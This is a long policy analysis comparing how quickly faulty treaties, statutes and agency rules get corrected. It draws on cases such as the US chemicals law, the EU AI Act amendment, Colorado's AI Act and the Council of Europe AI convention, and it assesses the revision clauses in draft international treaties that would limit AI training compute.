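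Investment treaties often passed through legislatures with hardly any opposition because few people could tell who would eventually bear the costs. When investors began winning claims against popular policies, opponents mobilised, but the treaties' beneficiaries were scattered and poorly organised. Trade agreements, by contrast, set exporters against protected industries from the beginning and often passed by narrow margins. Afterwards, exporters had the organisation and the motive to defend them.

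Trade treaties also deter withdrawal more strongly, since a country that leaves can expect others to raise tariffs on its exports. A poor country that abandons its promises to foreign investors faces no equivalent response, because the rich country's constitution usually protects property regardless of the treaty. Nzelibe sees the same weakness in the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, which several African governments threatened to leave once its burdens appeared to fall mainly on them.

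These differences make it hard to isolate the effect of a political fight. The threat of retaliation might have preserved trade treaties even if they had passed unopposed. The comparison also omits agreements that opponents defeated at ratification. And a treaty can keep its members even when one of its main institutions stops working, as the WTO's appeals system did in 2019.

If Nzelibe is right, however, the political fight that makes a treaty durable can also make its errors hard to correct. Exporters who fought for a trade agreement will defend the clauses that benefit them, including any that work badly for everyone else. A treaty without such defenders would be easier to correct, but governments may find it just as easy to leave.

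### Whether easy exit makes treaties less durable than statutes

One objection to the idea that treaties are unusually rigid is that governments can often leave them on six months' notice but usually need a legislative majority to repeal a statute. This fairly describes the United States. Joining a treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the Senate, but Nzelibe notes that lawyers now generally assume a president can end one alone.

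Other countries make leaving a treaty harder. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites constitutions, including Estonia's and Moldova's, that require parliament to approve some or all withdrawals. In 2017, a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal.

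Governments also leave treaties much less often than the rules allow. In his 2005 study, Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 treaties concluded in that period had lost a party. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

From 2000 to 2004, exits equalled about 0.7% of all ratifications since 1945. At that five-year rate, a treaty with sixty parties would lose two or three of them in thirty years. Even this rate overstates how often governments reject a treaty, because some exits only clear away obsolete agreements or accompany a move to a newer one. But it leaves out threats to leave, such as the American notice under the Warsaw Convention, so it understates how much governments use exit in bargaining.

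Another problem with the objection is that withdrawal ends only one country's membership, while repealing a statute ends the rule for everyone it covered. The other parties to a multilateral treaty normally remain bound, even if their number falls below the minimum that was needed to bring it into force, so a faulty rule can outlast many exits.

A state can undo a treaty by withdrawing if the treaty is worthless without it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and since Russia was the only other party, the treaty ended. If a leading power left a larger treaty, the text could remain in force but have little effect. Such a state can gain more by threatening to leave than a small one can, so changes that come from withdrawal or the threat of it will tend to be the ones powerful states want.

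Removing the exit clause would not necessarily make a treaty more durable. Helfer argues that the option to leave encourages more states to join and to accept more demanding obligations, although it also gives them less reason to invest in complying. States have also left organisations that had no exit clause, as the Soviet Union and eight of its allies did with the World Health Organization in the mid-twentieth century. They returned within a few years, and both sides agreed to treat the absence as a pause in their participation.

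## How quickly national statutes and agency rules are corrected

A legislature can repeal a faulty statute for everyone at once, but it must first pass the repeal. Some national laws stay faulty for decades, and a fair comparison with treaties has to include them along with the ones governments fix quickly. Much of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers have studied statutes and agency rules, and from the European Union, which has already amended its main law on AI.

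### What slows a statute

A US bill normally goes first to a committee of the House or the Senate, and most bills get no further. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster a bill by keeping debate open indefinitely. Ending the debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill that the House, most of the Senate and the president all support. If the president vetoes a bill, 34 senators can stop Congress from overriding the veto. Some tax and spending bills are exempt from the filibuster, but a correction to a safety rule would rarely qualify.

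A party can pass a correction alone if it holds the presidency, the House and 60 seats in the Senate. Since 1979, a party has held all three only for a few months in 2009 and early 2010. Most corrections outside the budget have therefore needed votes from both parties. An opposition party may agree that a statute is faulty and still withhold its votes, because it wants to deny the president a success or hopes to write its own version after the next election.

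A parliamentary government with a majority can move much faster. In February 2020, a man stabbed two people in London. He had recently been released automatically, halfway through a sentence for terrorism offences. Nine days after the attack, the British government introduced a bill to end automatic early release for such offenders. The bill became law 15 days later.

Political scientists have disagreed about how much party conflict reduces the output of Congress. David Mayhew argued that Congress was about as productive under divided government as when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94* re-examined his data, sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period by importance, and found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws. Neither count includes the faults that Congress failed to correct,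 so both are better measures of how many laws pass than of how long an error lasts.

Congress makes tens of thousands of individual changes to existing statutes in each two-year term, but some important laws hardly change. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that many "framework" statutes have become very hard to amend, and that political polarisation is making the problem worse. His examples include the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make rules.

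Courts can sometimes update a statute by reinterpreting it. In 1911, the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act prohibited all agreements between manufacturers and retailers to set minimum retail prices. In 2007, it overruled that decision and told courts to judge each agreement by its effects. The new interpretation applied nationwide at once, whereas reinterpreting a treaty depends on the parties' agreement. But the change took 96 years, and it was possible only because the Act's wording is so general. Courts and treaty parties have much less room to reinterpret a specific number.

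### Which statutes legislators amend

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that Congress changed major US laws sooner when they had been passed by diverse coalitions rather than strong, unified ones. According to a report on their follow-up research in the grants database Grantome, Congress also amended laws sooner when they had been passed under divided government.

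Party conflict can therefore make a law both harder to pass and more likely to change afterwards. Maltzman and Shipan argue that this happens because a strong coalition can entrench its policies, while a weaker one has to accept terms that are easier to undo. Laurens and colleagues found a similar pattern for treaties among divided governments. In both cases, an awkward compromise may leave more to revise.

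Amending a law does not necessarily correct it, since Congress may have strengthened it, weakened it or removed its most useful section. LSE's *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* describes repeals as part of a long contest between the two parties, such as the Republican attempts to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. If a new majority repeals a law it never wanted, the time until repeal reflects how long the old majority lasted, not how quickly Congress corrects mistakes.

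### A chemicals law that took forty years to fix

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to ban or restrict dangerous chemicals. But it let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without a safety review. To restrict one of them, the agency had to choose the least burdensome way of dealing with the risk.

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. Companies sued, and in 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. The EPA completed no further bans on existing chemicals under the old Act. In 1994, Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommended that Congress change the law.

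Reform bills failed for years because Republicans, Democrats, the chemical industry and health campaigners wanted different versions. Meanwhile, several states passed their own chemical laws, which fixed part of the problem and gave the industry a reason to want a single national standard. In 2016, the House approved an overhaul by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it that June.

If the fault became widely known with the court's ruling, Congress took 25 years to correct the statute. The new Act gave the EPA a workable power, but the agency still had to use it. Its next asbestos ban came in March 2024, 33 years after the ruling, and allowed up to 12 years to phase out some uses. The lopsided vote suggests that a correction can take this long even when few legislators oppose the final text. Most of the time was spent finding a version that enough people could accept.

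### What slows an agency rule

An agency can correct its own rule without a vote in Congress, but it normally has to publish a proposal and take comments first, a procedure called notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" to explain the final rule, but presidents, Congress and the courts have since added many more requirements.

For many rules, agencies must estimate the effects on small businesses and the paperwork the rules will create. For the most expensive rules, most agencies must also compare costs and benefits. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) looked at 12 rules that had gone through White House review and found that the review had changed ten of them, including five whose binding text changed.

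Courts add a further burden through "hard look" review, in which judges can strike down a rule if the agency has not explained its reasoning or answered the important objections. They can also reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, argues that agencies therefore must do most of the work before they publish anything, and that the proposal for a major rule often runs to hundreds of pages.

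National Park Service rules show how much more agencies now explain their decisions. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, found that the average final rule grew from 849 words in 1950–1975 to 4,014 in 1976–1990. In a 1959 rule, the agency stated only that it had considered all the relevant matters people had raised. In a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a park opposite the White House, it wrote nearly 6,000 words on the public's comments and another 6,000 on the rule's history and purpose. Such explanations take time to write, but they help outsiders find mistakes before a rule takes effect.

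### The ossification debate

Many legal scholars believe these requirements have made rulemaking so slow and expensive that it has "ossified". In the best-known account of the problem, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) warned that agencies were turning to less open ways of making policy to avoid the burden.

In later testimony to the US Senate, *Justice Denied*, McGarity (2013) said that an agency that has been through the expense and turmoil of writing a rule "has every incentive to leave well enough alone". For example, the law requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, but he said it had rarely finished a review unless a lawsuit forced it to. By the time it completed one revision, the next was already well under way. He added that agencies become less willing to experiment if they expect to be stuck with the result.

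Yackee and Yackee tested the general claim on the US Department of the Interior, which manages public land and protects endangered species. They collected the rules it proposed and issued through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990, and compared those proposed before the end of 1975 with those proposed after, since that was roughly when rulemaking was supposed to have ossified.

The share of rules the department finished within 200 days of proposing them fell from about 80% in the earlier period to 40% in the later one, and the share it finished within a year fell from 90% to 65%. In the later period, it took about two years to finish 90%. But it also issued over 50% more rules a year in that period, and fewer than 1% of all the rules in the study took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was weak.

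These percentages leave out proposals that the department never finished. About 12% of proposals failed in the later period, so about 57% of all proposals became final rules within a year (0.65 × 0.88). The failure rate was almost the same before 1976, which suggests that the new requirements did not make agencies abandon more proposals. The study could not detect rules that officials wanted but never proposed.

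Pierce replied that the study began measuring too late and included too many minor rules. He cited research by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues on 90 EPA rules, which took an average of four years to prepare before they were proposed and another year and a half to become final. He used this ratio to suggest that most of the Interior Department's rules really took six to eight years. That goes too far, because it applies the experience of complex air pollution standards to mostly routine rules. But he is right that the study left out the years before a proposal, as Yackee and Yackee acknowledged.

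Pierce also narrowed the disagreement a good deal by objecting that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. McGarity conceded that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones. Studies that concentrate on important rules, or count the time before the proposal, do find longer delays.

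| Source | Rules studied | Period measured | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal to final rule | 65% within one year, about 90% within two |
| Wagner and colleagues, cited by Pierce | 90 EPA rules | Start of work to final rule | About 5.5 years on average |
| GAO | 16 major or significant rules from four agencies | Start of work to final rule | About 4 years on average, ranging from 1 to nearly 14 |

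GAO chose its 16 rules at random from selected offices, but warned that they did not represent all agencies or all rules. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) summarises a larger study by the campaign group Public Citizen. The study found that economically significant rules took about two and a half years from their first appearance on the government's official agenda, and that EPA rules took almost four years.

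Agencies also differ greatly in how long rulemaking takes. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months across the government, but an average of ten years for four rules from the workplace safety agency. That agency expects strong resistance from industry and prepares for it.

It is less clear that the added procedures cause the delays. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss new research, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. A 2000 study of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies found that the rulings did not significantly hinder them in pursuing their goals. Yackee and Yackee's earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), which covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, found signs that procedural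 constraints might speed rules up, at least at first. Important rules may be slow mainly because they are technically difficult and people fight over them.

None of these figures separates corrections to existing rules from new rules. A correction can be easier, since the agency already knows the subject, or harder, since companies have invested in complying with the old version. A change to a limit on training compute would probably be controversial, so GAO's four years is a better guide than the Interior Department's one or two. Agencies can move faster when the law lets them skip the public proposal, as it does in some emergencies.

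### The first amendment to the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements were to start applying in stages. The most demanding requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Companies needed technical standards to show compliance, but the standards were late, and many of the national bodies that would check compliance were late being set up.

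The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, set out an amendment to the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament (2026) adopted an agreed text on 16 June, and the member governments approved it in the Council soon afterwards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Act's first requirements for high-risk AI systems would have applied. The amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

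Its main effect was to postpone deadlines, which the law firm Cooley lists.

| Requirement | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Each member state must run a "sandbox" where companies can test AI under supervision | August 2026 | August 2027 |
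| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The amendment also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026. A company breaks them if it sells a system for either purpose, or sells one that could foreseeably produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

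Other changes narrowed the Act. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's separate machinery law, and companies must help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. Legislators kept the Act's basic structure, its existing bans and its requirements for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. They also kept the August 2026 start date for other transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

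Reopening the Act let in subjects the Commission had not raised. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) compares the final text with the proposal and notes that the bans on sexual images came from Parliament and the Council. The two institutions also rejected some of what the Commission wanted, including the complete removal of companies' duty to train staff. Treaty sponsors fear this kind of wider bargaining, but here it ended within months.

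The change was quick even though the Council represents 27 governments. Most of the treaty amendments described earlier took years just to collect ratifications. The Council could approve this change by qualified majority, currently at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population, and the new text then bound every member state without ratification. Involving many countries therefore doesn't by itself make correction slow. But the EU can work this way only because every member state ratified the treaties that gave its institutions these powers.

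### Postponing a rule and correcting it

Postponing the high-risk requirements fixed one real fault, that companies would have had to comply before the standards were ready, but it left most of the requirements unchanged. People will go without any protection those requirements offer for another 12 or 16 months, and any design faults will still be there when the new dates arrive.

Because the standards and other support were late, the Commission had proposed that the requirements apply six or twelve months after it confirmed they were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, legislators will face the same choice as in 2026.

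A temporary delay can also have lasting effects. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

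Colorado postponed its AI law because legislators could not agree on how to correct it. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They tried to rewrite it in spring 2025 and failed. In a special session that August, they again failed to agree on the substance and moved the start date to the end of June 2026. In May 2026, before the original requirements took effect, they replaced the Act with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. Measured from the governor's request, the correction will have taken about two years and eight months.

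### Reversals by the US government

The fastest changes to US AI policy have come from the president and the agencies under his control. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, a formal instruction to the government's own agencies. Among other things, it required developers to report any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He did not need the consent of Congress or a public consultation.

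A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Export controls are exempt from the usual notice-and-comment procedure, so the department could issue the rule without first publishing a proposal. Companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, four months after the announcement, the department's new leaders said they would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It therefore lost its practical effect before the department had formally repealed it.

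Agencies can't normally drop a rule so easily. In 1981, the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not given adequate reasons, and the Transportation Department issued a new requirement the next year. Pierce criticises the decision for entrenching hard-look review, which slows the fixing of bad rules, but in this case the review protected a rule that saved lives.

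### The range within national law

How long it takes to change a national rule depends heavily on which institution made it and how many others have to agree. The examples below use different starting points for measuring time, so they give only a rough idea of the range.

| Change | Who had to act | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the 2023 executive order | The president | One day, after the order had lasted less than 15 months |
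| Ending early release for terrorist offenders in Britain | Parliament | 15 days from bill to law |
| Dropping the chip-export rule | One government department | Four months from issue to non-enforcement |
| Amending the EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Eight months from proposal to entry into force |
| Replacing Colorado's AI Act | State legislature and governor | About two years and eight months from the governor's request to the new law's start date |
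| Issuing a significant US agency rule | An agency, usually with White House review | About four years on average in GAO's sample |
| Overhauling the Toxic Substances Control Act | Congress and the president | 25 years from the court ruling to the new statute |

The slowest of these corrections took as long as some treaty changes. Congress took 25 years to repair the chemicals law, and the Basel Convention's ban on exporting hazardous waste took 24 years to enter into force. But those 24 years began only after governments had adopted the text, whereas Congress spent nearly all of its 25 years reaching agreement. The new Act then became law within weeks and bound companies in every state.

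When rules can be revised quickly, good ones are less secure too. The executive order and the export rule ended because a new president disagreed with the policy, and he could have removed well-designed rules just as quickly. According to the proposal for Maltzman and Shipan's follow-up research, people who expect a law to change also have little reason to invest in complying with it. In Colorado, a company that prepared early for the 2024 Act may have spent money on duties that never took effect, while a competitor that ignored them avoided the expense.

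## How long an error would last in an AI treaty and in national AI law

Legislators have already amended AI laws, but governments have never amended an AI treaty, because the first binding one has not yet entered into force. Estimates of how long an error would last in an AI treaty must therefore rely on the first one's wording, drafts that researchers have proposed, and the record of treaties on other subjects.

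### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that promotes human rights and democracy. In September 2024, it opened for signature a convention that requires parties to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can join too.

Under Article 28 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), a party's proposed amendment goes first to the conference of the parties for an opinion and then to the Committee of Ministers, where all 46 Council of Europe member states have a seat. The Committee can decline to approve the amendment, so states that never joined the convention help decide whether it changes. If the Committee approves the amendment, every party must accept it, and it enters into force 30 days after the last acceptance.

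Leaving is much quicker, since a party can withdraw under Article 35 at any time without giving a reason, and its exit takes effect three to four months later. Bolivia left the drug convention and rejoined without the one clause it objected to, but a party could not do this here, because the AI convention allows no reservations except one for federal states.

Nobody can use either procedure yet because the convention is not in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union in May. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. Bosnia and Herzegovina is a member state but the EU is not,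 so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from member states. Even if all three came in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until April 2027.

Switzerland shows why ratification is slow even when a government wants it. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention and signed it the next month. Before ratifying, it had to draft a law on matters such as transparency and data protection. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for opening a public consultation on the bill. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now gives spring 2027. Parliament will therefore receive the bill more than two years after the government decided to ratify.

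If the convention eventually has 20 parties and each takes three years on average to accept an amendment, the waiting-time formula used earlier for ratification gives about 10.8 years until the last acceptance. If each party also had a 2% chance of never accepting, the amendment would have a 67% chance of entering into force. With only five parties, the wait would be about 6.9 years, so a fault that governments notice early would be easier to fix than one they notice after more parties have joined.

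Three years may be an underestimate. If signatories took that long on average to ratify the convention itself, counting from the date each one signed, about nine of the 21 would have ratified it by the end of October 2026, but only two had. However, joining a new treaty usually takes more legal work than accepting a change to it, and the formula tends to predict the first ratifications too early.

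### A convention with little to correct

The convention contains no compute limit, list of banned systems or technical standard that could go out of date. Most of its articles require parties to "adopt or maintain measures" towards a general aim, such as accountability or privacy, and leave the choice of measures to them. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that the negotiators chose this approach so that the convention could cover new kinds of AI without amendments. The Council of Europe's older convention on cybercrime has lasted for decades in much the same way.

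A party can therefore correct most mistakes in its own law. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through its AI Act. Ten weeks later, an EU amendment postponing many of the Act's requirements took effect. The EU did not need any other party's consent, because the convention sets no dates for such requirements. Parties can also change their declarations about private companies at any time.

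Hoxtell argues that the general wording and exemptions that made the convention acceptable to many governments will probably make it less effective. Campaign groups warned during the negotiations that it could become a declaration of principles with little binding force. A treaty with few specific requirements for governments will prevent few harms, even though it will also contain few errors.

The exemptions could turn out to be errors. The convention does not cover national defence, and it mostly exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. If governments concluded that the greatest danger came from models still in development, removing the research exemption would take an amendment that every party accepted. Willing parties could instead write a supplementary treaty, which the preamble allows for, or regulate development at home, since Article 22 lets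 any party protect people more than the convention requires. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. If it does not ratify, none of these routes would bind American developers.

### Revision clauses in draft AI treaties

Researchers have also drafted treaties that would bind governments far more tightly, usually by limiting training compute. Such numerical limits go out of date, and the drafts provide very different ways of changing them.

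In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict research that would make AI more capable.

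A technical body would run the treaty under an Executive Council, which would at first have only two members, the United States and China. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either member could veto it. The council could also amend any article by consensus. The other parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The draft does not require anyone else to ratify the council's amendments before they take effect.

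This design removes most of the veto players that a treaty with sixty parties would normally have. Scher and colleagues explain that an agreement is more flexible when fewer governments must approve a change. But fifty-eight of the sixty would be bound by amendments they had no vote on, which makes Hohnerlein's concern about democratic control much more serious. Some constitutions might bar a government from accepting such a clause, and others might still require a parliamentary vote on each amendment.

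Article XIV of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let the treaty's staff change definitions and methods of implementation if a majority of its executive council agreed. Every party would have to accept a change to the treaty's purposes or voting procedures, and a third of them would have to support considering it first.

A change can also pass more quickly if the council recommends it to all the parties and none rejects it within 90 days. With sixty parties that each had a 2% chance of rejecting it, the change would have a 30% chance of passing. If all sixty had to ratify it instead, and each took three years on average, the last ratification would come after about 14 years. Treating silence as consent could save most of that time, but not if even one government was determined to object.

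*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop, which the parties would meet at least once a year to review. The draft describes the limit as an imperfect proxy that governments will have to update. A new international agency would have the power to adjust the limit, but the parties would negotiate its creation only after joining the treaty. The draft has no amendment clause and no voting rule for the yearly review. If the negotiations over the agency failed, a new limit would bind only the parties that accepted it, under the default rules of the Vienna Convention.

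Finke surveyed treaties comparable to an agreement limiting AI compute and found none that sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He recommends that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

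An expiry date changes which side benefits from a deadlock. Under a treaty of unlimited duration, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, a government that likes the existing limit can keep it by refusing every change. Under Finke's plan, the limit would lapse after five years unless the parties agreed to extend it, so that government would have to persuade the others to renew. A deadlock would then end an over-strict limit, but it could also end a sound one. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limit to expire would spend its last years preparing to train larger models.

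| Proposal | Who could change the compute limit | Who could amend the main text | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Head of the technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China | The United States and China | Every three years |
| If Anyone Builds It | Treaty staff with a majority of the council | Every party | Every three years |
| Miotti | An agency that governments have yet to create | No clause, so the default rules apply | At least yearly |
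| Finke | The parties, once they agree on conditions | Not specified | After five years, with a possible two-year extension |

### Hard to amend and hard to weaken

Scher and colleagues left some kinds of change difficult. They describe treaties as "hard-to-amend (and thus hard-to-weaken)", and count it as an advantage that companies or a new government could not quickly loosen the limits. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of their examples, have never amended it, but they have used conferences every five years to adapt how they apply it.

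The strength of this argument depends on how the harm from wrongly relaxing a limit compares with the harm from wrongly keeping it. Suppose a strict amendment clause delays every justified relaxation by ten years and stops every mistaken one. Suppose also that nine in ten proposals are justified, and that each year of delay to a justified relaxation does one unit of harm. For every ten proposals, the clause does 90 units of harm through delay and prevents one mistaken relaxation, so it is worthwhile if that mistake would have done more than 90 units of harm. People will readily accept the delay if they think the mistake could cause human extinction, but not if they think it would mean a few more cyberattacks while the delay holds back medical research.

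The calculation also assumes that a strict clause blocks bad proposals and lets good ones through. But a government with a veto can block whatever it dislikes, and it could let a dangerous relaxation through because its own companies would profit. A strict clause also makes the limit just as hard to tighten as to loosen. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the emergency power helps for only 30 days, after which either the United States or China could restore the looser limit.

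### Four kinds of error

The error in the running example is a compute limit set at the wrong number. This kind of error is the easiest to describe and often the easiest to fix. An AI rule could also contain a wrong definition, give power to the wrong institution or serve the wrong purpose.

One definition in Miotti's draft might already need correcting, because it counts only operations on numbers stored in a 32-bit format. Developers now do most training in 16-bit or smaller formats, which are faster, so the limit, read literally, would miss most of the computation in a modern training run. The parties could agree to read the definition more sensibly, but a developer accused of breaking the limit could cite the literal wording in its defence. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by counting operations in any format.

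A treaty would have the wrong institution if, for example, it gave control to two governments and a third country then became a leading developer. It would have the wrong purpose if it restricted the training of new models and most of the harm turned out to come from the use of existing ones.

The table compares how long each error might last in four kinds of rule. Times marked "evidence" come from a case or study described earlier, while those marked "inference" are based only on how the procedure works.

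| Error | Agency rule | Statute | Treaty annex | Treaty's main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | About 4 years for significant US rules (evidence) | 8 months for the dates in the EU's AI Act (evidence) | 1 to 2 years from proposal if governments agree (evidence) | 8.1 years from adoption for the Kyoto Protocol's second round of targets (evidence) |
| Wrong definition | About 4 years, since the procedure is the same (inference) | 25 years for the legal test in the US chemicals law (evidence) | 20 months from proposal for the nerve agents, but nearly 12 years from publication of their structures (evidence) | 10.8 years from adoption for the scope of the nuclear material convention (evidence) |
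| Wrong institution | As long as a new statute takes (inference) | Months to decades, as for other statutes (inference) | As long as amending the main text takes (inference) | 5.1 years from adoption for voting power in the IMF, and at least 39 for seats on the ILO's governing body (evidence) |
| Wrong purpose | As long as a new statute takes, though a government may stop enforcing the rule sooner (inference) | 2 years and 8 months for Colorado's AI Act (evidence) | Usually as long as amending the main text takes (inference) | 24.2 years from adoption for the change from controlling hazardous waste exports to banning them (evidence) |

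These times do not all start at the same point. The four-year figure for agency rules includes the work before a proposal, while the figures for treaties' main texts start at adoption, after years of negotiation, so the comparison makes main texts look faster to change than they are. On the other hand, most cells rest on one or two cases, and slow cases attract more attention. Only the EU and Colorado cases concern AI, and none of the evidence on treaties does.

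Correcting a wrong number can be as quick in a treaty annex as in domestic law. Once governments agree on a new limit, the procedures described earlier for ozone, shipping and chemical weapons could bring it into force sooner than a US agency usually finishes a significant rule. Reaching agreement is harder, as the shipping climate plan showed. Amending a treaty's main text is usually much slower, particularly if every party has to accept the change.

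The other errors are harder to fix through an annex, because drafters seldom let an annex change who has power or what a treaty is for. The 1982 whaling ban is an exception. An agency cannot change the statute that created it either, but the legislature can, usually by a majority vote.

Errors in a treaty's institutions may last longest. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, both members of the two-member council would have to agree to replace it, and each would have to give up its veto. This is a two-government case of Scharpf's joint-decision trap.

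### Limits that are too strict or too lax

A country can raise an over-strict limit alone if the limit is in national law, but not if it is in a treaty. The extra delay from using a treaty is therefore the time it takes to amend the treaty, minus the time the country would have needed to change its own law.

Drafters can shorten this delay by allowing exceptions. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body authorise training runs above the limit for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. In the running example, medical developers could train their larger models while everyone else kept to the old limit. The exception would be less useful if a medical model could also do dangerous things, since a large model trained on medical data may learn other skills too.

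A lax treaty limit usually leaves each country free to set a stricter one, as Miotti's draft states. If a harm stays within one country, such as that from a biased hiring tool, that country can correct the error as fast as its own law allows.

When a danger crosses borders, one country may achieve little by tightening its own limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A government that expects this has less reason to tighten its own law, even if it agrees the common limit is too high.

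Without a treaty, correcting a shared problem through national laws can still depend on the slowest country. Suppose five countries host nearly all large training runs, and each takes three years on average to pass a stricter law. The last of the five would finish after about 6.9 years, the same as if all five had to ratify an amendment at the same pace. National law is faster at correcting rules for people inside the country, but five separate legislatures would not necessarily correct a shared problem sooner than a treaty would, and they might take longer because each could wait to see whether the others acted.

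The table sets out these differences for a danger that crosses borders.

| | National law alone | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit too strict | Each country can raise its own limit | Countries must amend the treaty, use an exception, leave or breach |
| Limit too lax | Each country can tighten its own limit, but foreign developers are unaffected | Each country can tighten its own limit, but all the important parties must agree before the correction is complete |

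### A limit that changes while governments debate it

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year on average. An unchanged limit on training computation therefore permits more capable models every year. At that rate, after *t* years, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one that originally needed 3ᵗ times as much computation.

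| Time before a new limit takes effect | Example of a procedure that takes this long | Increase in what the old limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | The EU's amendment to its AI Act | 2 times |
| 22 months | A MARPOL amendment, from circulation to entry into force | 7.5 times |
| 4 years | A significant US agency rule | 81 times |
| 10.8 years | Acceptance by all of 20 parties | About 140,000 times |

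The last figure mainly shows that a fixed number is unsuitable for a treaty that takes a decade to amend. There is no good reason to expect the trend to hold that long, and it could speed up suddenly. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of average progress. Their draft restricts research partly to slow the trend, and if that worked, there would be more time to correct the treaty's numbers.

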